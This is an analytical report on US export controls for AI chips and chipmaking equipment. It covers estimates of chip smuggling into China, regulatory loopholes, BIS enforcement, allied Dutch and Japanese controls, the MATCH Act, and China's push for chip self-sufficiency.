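Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. Its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026; price in Singapore dollars). In October, Malaysia intercepted another shipment of servers, worth 12.2 million US dollars (Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). In both cases the sender had declared the servers as ordinary components.

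Public records also show smaller deals. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company data, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025. These sums are far smaller than those in the Supermicro case, but C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents.

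### From known cases to a total

The most detailed attempt to estimate the rest is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers chips that smugglers physically moved into China up to the end of 2025. Epoch made two estimates, one from chips leaving the legal supply chain and one from chips on sale in China, and combined them. In simplified form, the first is:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really arrived ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

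Epoch began with a list of twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, ranging down to a student with six chips. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of those H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly had far fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

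Epoch then discounted for false or exaggerated allegations. It assumed that reports are about 80 per cent accurate overall and adjusted the big cases separately. The Supermicro indictment traces only $510 million of servers to China, all of it in April and May 2025, but says that most of the servers went there. Epoch therefore counted between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

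The evidence is thinnest for the last step, correcting for undetected smuggling. Epoch's central assumption is that about 25 per cent of smuggling has been detected, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives the upper limit as 60). It based the central figure partly on research into other concealed crimes, which puts the detection rate at about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It expected chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments.

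This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. If a quarter of the median total has been detected, Epoch is in effect accepting about 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents as real arrivals. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and about 160,000 at 80 per cent. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the detection rate, and new indictments will not resolve it.

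Epoch's second estimate is based on the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise openly for customers. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid the market. For 2024, it assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips passed through them. Taking 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, gives 117,000 chips, or about 143,000 with the allowance. Epoch's full calculation for 2024 and 2025 has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

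Epoch averages the two to get its final estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the computing power Epoch thinks China had, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would make up most of it.

The range is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty only to the extent that their errors are unrelated, and these errors are partly related. Five of the twelve cases appear in both estimates, and Epoch acknowledges that some of the chips on sale in China in 2025 may be the ones Supermicro's employees allegedly diverted.

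### Do other estimates agree?

An earlier study, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, and possibly anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It extrapolated from known cases along two routes, small orders through shell companies and large orders by cloud companies that smugglers set up as fronts. Epoch AI compares the numbers of chips in its own estimate with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk:

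| Year | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

The estimates differ more in computing power. Epoch's median for 2024 is 159,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 103,000 for CNAS, because Epoch assumed smugglers were moving more of the newer chips.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its estimate of the Chinese market on the CNAS work. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers would therefore affect all three. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But it regards the sellers' figures as unreliable, and sellers may advertise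 chips they don't yet have.

Trade records are a better check because they don't come from reporters or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch, September 2026) compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since smugglers have much more reason to deceive Malaysian customs than Chinese customs.

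At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, just over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all routes. That share seems plausible for one country. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port and the exporter records it as the destination. The discrepancy makes very low estimates of smuggling harder to believe, but it doesn't confirm any particular total.

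Smuggling also depends on how strict the rules are. The Financial Times found that over $1 billion of banned chips reached China between April and July 2025, when Washington had stopped sales of the H20 there. A stricter limit can increase smuggling while reducing the total supply, so a rise in smuggling doesn't by itself show that a control has failed.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", The Wire China reported in September 2025. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, published a report on smuggling that criticised Nvidia. The company asked for a meeting within an hour and, he says, made the same argument to him.

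Much evidence of smuggling already existed by then. Singapore had charged three people in February 2025 over servers worth $390 million, which the press linked to Nvidia chips, and CNAS counted six news outlets that had independently found large-scale smuggling. A later plea deal in the Hao Global case indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China, so the claim that chips were smuggled there no longer depends on untested allegations or on what smugglers tell reporters.

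One episode suggests that Nvidia's own checks were weak. According to a press report that Epoch AI quotes, a broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker, and the order was so large that Nvidia required its staff to inspect the installation. If the report is right, the inspection did not stop the deal.

Researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100, in Chinese AI models (Outlook India, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, 2026). This doesn't prove that the chips reached China, because a developer could have rented them abroad.

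Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, so it may not know where each one ends up. It could defend that narrower claim, but not knowing would be a reason to track chips better, not to deny that diversion happens.

### Huawei's order at TSMC

Huawei's largest known breach of the controls relied on dies ordered from TSMC through an intermediary, not on smuggling finished Nvidia chips. The foreign direct product rule had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC made the dies, apparently without knowing whom they were for, and Huawei received them. TSMC alerted the US government in October 2024. By April 2025, it faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more.

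More than 2.9 million dies, SemiAnalysis's figure, would be enough to make about 1.45 million of Huawei's 910C chips, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. That is an upper limit, because some dies fail and Huawei was short of the memory to go with them. Still, this one scheme could have given China more computing power than all the smuggling in Epoch's median estimate.

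BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which covers factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Foundries must now presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a controlled AI chip, unless a trusted company designed it or other checks show that it isn't. They could previously accept a customer's false account of what a chip was for, but now they have to verify the account and file quarterly reports with BIS.

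The foundry rule had a weak point that few people noticed, which Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, explained in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The rule determines how a chip is classified but doesn't itself require a licence. The licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued the same month. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it may have left foundries free to send controlled chips to an intermediary in, say, Singapore without a licence.

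BIS denies this and points out that it never withdrew the foundry rule. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, thinks the decision arguably nullified the foundry rule. Nobody has shown that another company repeated Huawei's scheme in this period, but that scheme went unnoticed until Huawei had obtained millions of dies.

### Could Chinese subsidiaries buy chips legally?

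The same announcement in May 2025 caused a larger dispute over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for these subsidiaries to a different part of the regulations and made it part of the worldwide system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, it left unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, still needed a licence.

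On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" argued that the license requirement was no longer in force. According to Hawkins, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, people outside the administration wrote the memo, and it spread quickly through the government. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS stated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement was still in force because it was older than the Diffusion Rule.

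Some Trump officials and export control lawyers privately disagreed, believing the sales had been legal until that Sunday. BIS insisted to Hawkins that the loophole had never existed and that anyone who had sold without a licence had broken the law. Nvidia also dismissed the idea and said its partners had always acted as though they needed licences. The loophole could not have applied to Nvidia's direct sales, which were under separate controls, but most customers buy the chips inside servers that other companies assemble.

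The size of this route is almost unknown. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* gives an estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips, but it comes from a single unnamed industry source, which is weak evidence for such a large number. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thought Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying at scale. Hawkins, however, found it unclear whether any such sales had taken place, and at least some sellers had applied for licences to supply the Chinese company Alibaba in Malaysia.

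Critics saw the guidance as an admission that the controls had not been enforced. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) infers that American firms had made illicit sales, partly from BIS's decision to let data centres keep using chips they already had. But BIS would have had even more reason to allow that if the purchases had been legal. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers who spoke to the South China Morning Post saw the guidance more as a clarification than a new restriction.

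If BIS was right about the law, it had left exporters unsure about one of its most important rules for a year. If its critics were right, it had accidentally allowed sales to Chinese buyers in much of the world.

### Renting instead of buying

Renting computing time required no deception, because the controls covered shipments of chips and a renter receives no chips. According to Epoch AI, such rentals were generally permitted before the rules changed, as long as neither the customer nor the use was restricted. In 2025, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build AI models on Nvidia servers there. The Malaysian government said it was checking the story (Fortune, 2025).

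ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented chips is just over a million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips. These figures are uncertain, but they suggest that Chinese developers gained more from a legal gap that let them rent chips than from smuggling, which attracts most of the press coverage. BIS had known about the gap since at least October 2023 but did not create a specific licence requirement for data centres serving Chinese customers until it issued a rule in November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

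### Did obscurity weaken enforcement?

BIS is a small agency with a lot to police. CNAS put its total budget at $191 million in 2025, and its budget for enforcing export controls at about $55 million. The enforcement budget is roughly 2 per cent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three cases uncovered by the press.

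Funding for enforcement had fallen in real terms, even though BIS took on the new chip controls and a large set of controls on Russia in 2022. The Wire China reported an exodus of specialist staff from the Commerce Department in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) found that BIS was still losing staff in April 2026.

Low salience could cause this. Officials could write the 2022 rules without Congress, but only Congress could pay for more investigators, and few voters would notice if it didn't. After chips became a political issue, the White House asked for $313 million for BIS for 2026, an increase of 64 per cent. That fits the explanation, but known smuggling had also grown by then and would have justified the request anyway.

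Better-known controls leak too. The controls on Russia followed an invasion that led the news for months, yet smugglers have continued to supply Russia with American technology, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that in November 2026 Chinese companies were advertising restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers through warehouses in Hong Kong. The comparison is flawed because the same underfunded agency, BIS, enforces both sets of controls, and the publicity around the Russia policy did not make BIS better known.

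Tax is a cleaner comparison. Culpepper gives income tax as an example of an issue that is always loud, yet the research Epoch drew on suggests that tax authorities detect only about a quarter of evasion. People who hide their actions are hard to catch under any regime, and AI chips are small, valuable and legal to sell once they are in China. More public attention might have brought BIS a larger budget, but it would not have ended smuggling.

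BIS also had cheap options. CNAS recommended that it use its existing powers to make companies report each export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, so it could track the chips after they left the United States. CNAS also proposed software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could have started requiring the reports without new money from Congress, so its small budget is only a partial excuse.

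Money explains the legal gaps even less. The confusion over subsidiaries and foundries came from a decision to stop enforcing one rule without checking what else depended on it. BIS drafted two replacements, either of which would have settled both questions, but issued neither. It then clarified the position on subsidiaries two days after the date of the memo that alarmed the White House and Congress. The Standard reported that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, wrote to BIS about foundries in June. Warren followed in July, and BIS tightened the foundry rule in November. Specialists outside the administration were able to find these mistakes because the regulations were public. Attention from politicians then got BIS to act, well before most voters knew about the problem.

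## Did allied governments adopt matching controls?

The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment after the United States acted, and later tightened them, but neither went as far as Washington wanted. The widest gap is in servicing, because ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are still allowed to maintain machines in advanced Chinese chip plants, while their American competitors are not. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law to force the allies to match US controls.

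### Why only one of the two bans could work alone

The US chip ban could work without new laws in any other country because the foreign direct product rule covered AI chips made abroad, including those from TSMC.

The October 2022 rules did not extend US jurisdiction to foreign chipmaking machines in the same way, so a machine that ASML built in the Netherlands was largely a matter for Dutch law. US officials started with the tools they could control. Alan Estevez of BIS told the CNAS audience in October 2022 that 11 or so of the newly restricted tools came only from American manufacturers. Losing access to them would disrupt a Chinese factory, since a production line needs all of its machines. Estevez conceded that ASML or Tokyo Electron could develop equivalents over time, but he expected a deal with the allies before then.

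The restriction on Americans' work in China did affect foreign companies. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* reports that ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rules. But a company could avoid the restriction by sending non-American staff. In briefings that month, US officials acknowledged that they had no commitments from allies and that their controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

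### The down payment

Washington had been talking privately with the Dutch and Japanese for months without agreement when it issued the October 2022 rules. Estevez said the allies kept asking the United States to show it had "skin in the game", and he described the rules as a "down payment". Supporters of acting first also argued that long negotiations would have given China time to divide the allies.

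The approach seems to have worked, at least at first. According to The Wire China, the talks sped up once the rules were out. Jake Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in January 2023, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow the American lead, less than four months after the rules appeared. The three governments never published the understanding in full.

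Acting first weakened Washington's negotiating position. It could no longer offer to hold back its own rules in exchange for allied ones. American equipment makers were already losing business, and they expected their government to make foreign rivals lose it too. Estevez had promised them fairness on this point, and the allies knew that the Americans needed a deal.

### What the allies restricted

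ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, were already off limits to China. In March 2023 the Netherlands agreed to also restrict the best of the older deep ultraviolet machines, starting with the NXT:2000i. According to CSIS, these machines can make chips at 14 nanometres and below, and the Dutch also agreed to restrict tools for building up a pattern in several exposures, the technique SMIC used for Huawei's 7-nanometre phone processor. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Netherlands criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own that year and has tightened them several times since.

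Japan reluctantly adopted similar controls. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor of technology policy at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing AI for military use, but he also thought it "obvious" that Japan was following the United States. By his account, the government decided it could accept losing Chinese sales but not a conflict with Washington.

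The three governments continued to disagree about which tools to restrict, which Chinese companies to target and whether their citizens could service machines in China. American rules were stricter on all three points:

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | The most advanced machines for any buyer in China, and a longer list for named organisations | Narrower national controls, which in the Dutch case include the better DUV machines |
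| Chinese customers | More companies restricted | Fewer companies restricted |
| Servicing at advanced plants | Prohibited for American toolmakers | Still allowed for ASML and Tokyo Electron |

A ban on servicing could eventually stop the machines China already has, which a ban on new sales does not affect. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for tougher rules, says China has imported hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands. These are DUV machines that print finer patterns by shining light through a thin layer of water.

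Experts disagree about how soon the machines would stop working. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in their customers' plants to calibrate tools and replace parts, and that some experts think every machine would be out of action within a year without them. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of these engineers are Chinese, hired locally, and could go to work for the chipmakers at higher pay. Parts would be a bigger problem. A DUV machine needs a new laser from time to time, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, though a Chinese supplier might fill in. China's own etching and deposition machines, which carve the silicon and add layers to it, are already close to good enough for advanced chips. But China has no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines, so the Dutch rule on servicing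 matters more than the Japanese one.

Specialists disagree about whether the allies have aligned with the US. *Where the Chips Fall* concluded that Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted "equivalent restrictions", but the servicing gap and BIS's own admission that allied controls fall short suggest otherwise. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, insists that European controls are effective and have "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). Even if he is right, that doesn't answer the American complaint, which is mostly about sales and services that Dutch and Japanese law allows.

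### Pressure, then exemptions

After the first agreement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo led the effort to get more from the allies. She said publicly that when she set rules she had to make "damn sure" China couldn't buy the same things from Japan, South Korea or Europe. A person familiar with the negotiations told The Wire China that she was very willing to threaten allies.

In its December 2024 rules, BIS claimed authority over nearly all foreign chipmaking machines but exempted those from Japan and the Netherlands. The claim strengthened Washington's threat to overrule its allies, while the exemption rewarded both countries for having their own controls and left their companies under national law. Where a Dutch or Japanese rule was weaker than the American one, the weaker rule applied.

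### Who kept selling to China?

China was still buying a lot of foreign equipment years after the agreement. ASML earned 27 per cent of its revenue from China in 2025 and about 16 per cent from the United States, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026.

The fall in China's share of ASML's sales could reflect tighter controls, the end of stockpiling by Chinese buyers, or faster growth in ASML's sales elsewhere. Some stockpiling did occur, and CSIS found evidence of it in the first year of the controls. Buyers had good reason to order early, because the Dutch agreed to their first restrictions months after the American ones and added more later, and a lithography machine delivered before a rule took effect could keep making chips for years.

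American companies also stayed in the Chinese market. In a statement supporting the MATCH Act, former White House official Chris McGuire says that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese one and the third largest American one. Rep. Goodlander's office published the statement in *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. The rankings include equipment for ordinary chips, so they don't show how much reached advanced plants. But they suggest that American toolmakers kept a large Chinese business while complaining about foreign rivals.

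That complaint is stronger against Tokyo Electron than against ASML. Applied Materials and Lam Research don't make lithography machines, so they cannot have lost lithography orders to ASML. They do compete with Tokyo Electron in etching and deposition, where a Chinese plant that can't get an American tool may buy a Japanese one. According to ChinaTalk, servicing tools in China provides up to 25 per cent of some allied companies' income. That figure looks too high for ASML, since its whole Chinese business, including new machines, was 27 per cent of its revenue in 2025.

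### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan matter mainly as makers of chips. Their governments had not imposed similar measures when the 2022 rules came out, and Washington responded largely by regulating their companies. The foreign direct product rule, which doesn't depend on a matching law in Taipei or Seoul, governs what TSMC may make for Chinese customers and, since December 2024, which memory stacks Samsung and SK Hynix may sell them.

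These companies also own factories in China that need American tools. SK Hynix indicated in October 2022 that it might sell its memory operations there because of the new rules. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC then obtained one-year licences to keep their plants running, but *A Seismic Shift* reports that they saw the licences as a warning rather than a concession. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to ship equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries, and applied a similar restriction to TSMC.

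In December 2025 China began requiring chip plants to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, but it gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines. Their factories in China can therefore depend on permission from both Washington and Beijing.

Regulating companies directly is quick and avoids a debate in an allied parliament. But it works only where the United States has leverage over the company. It also gives the allied government no part in the policy and little reason to help enforce it.

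### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. Its Senate sponsors argued that the existing arrangement "puts American companies last" (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). The bill thus has a commercial purpose as well as a security one, and would give American toolmakers much of what they had sought since 2022.

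The text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), sets a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

- Within 60 days, officials must list the machines and Chinese plants that the act covers.
- Within 90 days, they must brief Congress on their talks with allies.
- By day 150, they must either certify that every allied supplier country has matched the American controls or name those that haven't, and extend US controls to equipment from the countries they name.
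- They may postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply.

The bill covers all immersion DUV machines regardless of performance, so it goes well beyond the Dutch restriction of 2023. It would ban servicing at advanced plants and at any facility that SMIC, Huawei or certain other Chinese companies have ever owned. It exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China, which protects Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. The bill claims authority over foreign machines on the same basis as the December 2024 rule, but it would end the special treatment of Japan and the Netherlands unless they comply.

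The bill as introduced expires after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates the case when it describes the resulting controls as almost "immutable". A president can simply drop the controls now, but could not do so during those five years. The bill also keeps the exemption from the usual rule-making procedure, so BIS could write the detailed regulations as quietly as it wrote those of 2022.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill. By July, lawmakers were trying to attach it and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). By then, negotiators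 had softened the servicing rule so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than being banned outright. The effect of this change depends on how BIS handles the applications.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. JPMorgan expects the MATCH Act to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. That would be about half of ASML's Chinese business if China still accounted for a fifth of its revenue by then.

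### Europe objects in public

The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill since at least June and began confronting the US openly in late November. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that, if it passed, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico). Germany has a direct interest because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own direct appeal (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)).

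The White House told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to a senior European official whom 葉 cites. Sjoerdsma's plan to ask for non-enforcement suggests that, after losing in public, the Dutch still hope to settle the matter privately with the executive branch.

The United States has tried to compel its allies before and failed. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would provoke less resistance, because it follows years of negotiation and threatens particular companies rather than Europe's energy supply. That may understate the likely resistance, since ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company and the Dutch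 regard control over its exports as a question of sovereignty.

*New Momentum, Old Problems* doubts that the allies could comply in time even if they wanted to. It argues that Japan and the Netherlands cannot impose controls on their own outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that a separate agreement on DUV machines would take a lot of legislative work. The first claim is too strong, because the Netherlands restricted some DUV machines in 2023. The paper is more convincing in its worry that BIS is poorly prepared for 150 days of technical talks, because it has lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier agreements and has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments.

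### Did privacy help?

The case for private diplomacy rests mainly on 2023, when two governments with valuable companies to protect agreed within months to restrict sales to one of those companies' largest markets. *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls many of the allied steps "discreet" and says the governments were trying to limit Chinese retaliation. The Dutch government faced such retaliation in 2025 after it took back control of Nexperia, a maker of ordinary chips, partly because of American pressure. China's response disrupted supply chains so badly that Honda shut down plants in Mexico. Ministers can accept such risks more easily in a quiet agreement than after a public ultimatum from Washington.

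The allies may instead have agreed to as little as they could. Doug O'Laughlin of SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that they were "being dragged along", and the gaps in their controls fit that description. The Dutch restricted some new machines but protected ASML's service business in China. Culpepper's account of structural power would predict this, since the Dutch economy depends on ASML's success and few Dutch voters were following the rules on maintenance contracts.

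The allies had already refused to match American rules on servicing when the talks were private, so the public fight of 2026 is weak evidence that publicity destroys cooperation. They object to the cost and to taking orders from Washington. The bill would also require much more than the 2023 agreement did, and it follows American tariffs on Europe and threats to annex Greenland, so it is a poor test of what a public request to friendlier allies might have achieved.

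Secrecy left the policy with few defenders abroad. Officials reached the 2023 understanding among themselves, and allied governments never had to persuade voters that keeping these machines from China served their countries' security. When Congress demanded more restrictions, Dutch politicians could present all the controls as an American imposition on a Dutch company, and they had no earlier public commitment to uphold.

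Publicity also gives Chinese chipmakers advance notice of new controls. According to the MATCH Act's text, China could use a delay to stockpile equipment. Chinese chipmakers have been able to read the bill since April 2026, and if it passes in December with the original deadlines, they could have up to 240 more days to buy machines and spare parts before allied controls have to match US ones.

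## Did the controls alert China and speed up its own chip industry?

The October 2022 rules probably sped up China's effort to make its own AI chips, although Beijing had started that effort long before. It is much harder to show that the rules alerted Beijing to the importance of AI, because ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks later and drew worldwide attention to the technology.

Secrecy could have helped only with the attention hazard, which works through information. The Treasury's warning was about supply, and a country that can no longer buy a product has a reason to learn to make it, even if nobody explains why the sales stopped.

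### What Beijing could learn from the rule

In the autumn of 2022, people at the leading AI companies widely believed that models would keep improving as developers used more compute. Few outsiders did, and even the White House was not sure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire recalled that some colleagues were certain of it, while he thought it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee".

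A foreign government could learn from the rule that Washington would give up a large market to keep AI chips out of China. BIS cited weapons and surveillance as its reasons, but a Chinese engineer could have worked out from the link-speed test that Washington was also worried about the training of large models.

Senior officials also publicized the policy, beginning with Sullivan's speech in September. Ten days after the rule came out, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the post-Cold War world had ended and that technology was central to the new competition, according to The Wire China. The policy was quiet only in that American voters ignored it, which did not hide it from Beijing.

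It is uncertain how much Beijing changed its plans in response to the October 2022 rule. Any rise in Chinese spending on AI from 2023 could be due to the rule, to ChatGPT or to both. The Chinese government had also made AI and chips public priorities before the rule. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, and the five-year plan of March 2021 listed AI and integrated circuits among seven frontier fields for major research programmes. Beijing may still have learned from the rule how closely Washington thought AI and chips were connected.

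According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Chinese leaders became convinced that the export controls were part of an all-out campaign to undercut their economy, and Sullivan spent part of his private meetings with the Chinese diplomat Wang Yi arguing otherwise. This account comes mainly from American officials, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders thought.

Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the podcast with McGuire, supported the controls in 2022. He now argues that if Washington had instead treated China as a fellow AI power, the two countries might have worked together to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that the White House had considered and rejected this. He thinks that Chinese officials see arms control as something the Americans used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War, and that a clear American lead is safer than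 joint management.

On a recent trip to China, Mallaby found academics and heads of AI laboratories seriously debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions. This is evidence that they were interested, but it doesn't show that Xi's government would have agreed to anything. The controls did not rule out all cooperation, since Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

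### Plans older than the controls

China began trying to replace foreign chip technology at least 16 years before the October 2022 rules. In 2006 the government launched a programme of grants for companies developing chipmaking machines. The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023) explains that each company worked on a separate part of the manufacturing process, so together they covered most types of machine. By 2015 the Big Fund, a state investment fund, was investing in the equipment maker AMEC, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

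The Chinese industrial plan Made in China 2025 dates from 2015. An accompanying advisory document called for Chinese chip production to equal 49 to 75 per cent of the home market by 2030. It also called for Chinese companies to master extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology of ASML's best machines, by 2025.

The first Trump administration then imposed controls on the telecommunications firm ZTE in April 2018 and on Huawei in 2019. CSIS calls these controls a landmark for China's national security officials, who already treated self-sufficiency in chips as a leading policy. Tarun Chhabra told ChinaTalk that from then on, Beijing saw depending on the United States for advanced technology as "a bad bet."

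China's state chip funds allow a rough test of whether the 2022 controls changed the trend in state funding. The first fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, and the second raised 204 billion in 2019. With the same growth rate, a third would have raised about 300 billion. China announced the third fund in May 2024, again after about five years, with 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. This was about $6 billion above the trend.

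Two funds are too few to establish a trend, and the second followed the actions against ZTE and Huawei. The figures also leave out local subsidies and bank loans. Still, the funding looks more like a continuation of an old programme than the start of a new one.

Research on patents suggests the same. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links Chinese patents from 2000 to 2025 to the scientific papers behind them. The patents relied increasingly on Chinese science, and by 2025 they were more likely to draw on it than on any other country's. This rise began well before the chip controls. But the study covers many fields, and building a lithography machine takes much more than knowing the science behind it.

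### What the controls added

The controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to support their government's long-standing goal of self-sufficiency in chips. Before October 2022, a Chinese internet company that needed AI chips had good reason to buy Nvidia's, which were faster and had better software. Afterwards, it had to worry that Washington would ban the chips it had built its data centres around. Chinese suppliers therefore gained large customers willing to accept a worse product and help improve it, which subsidies alone had not given them.

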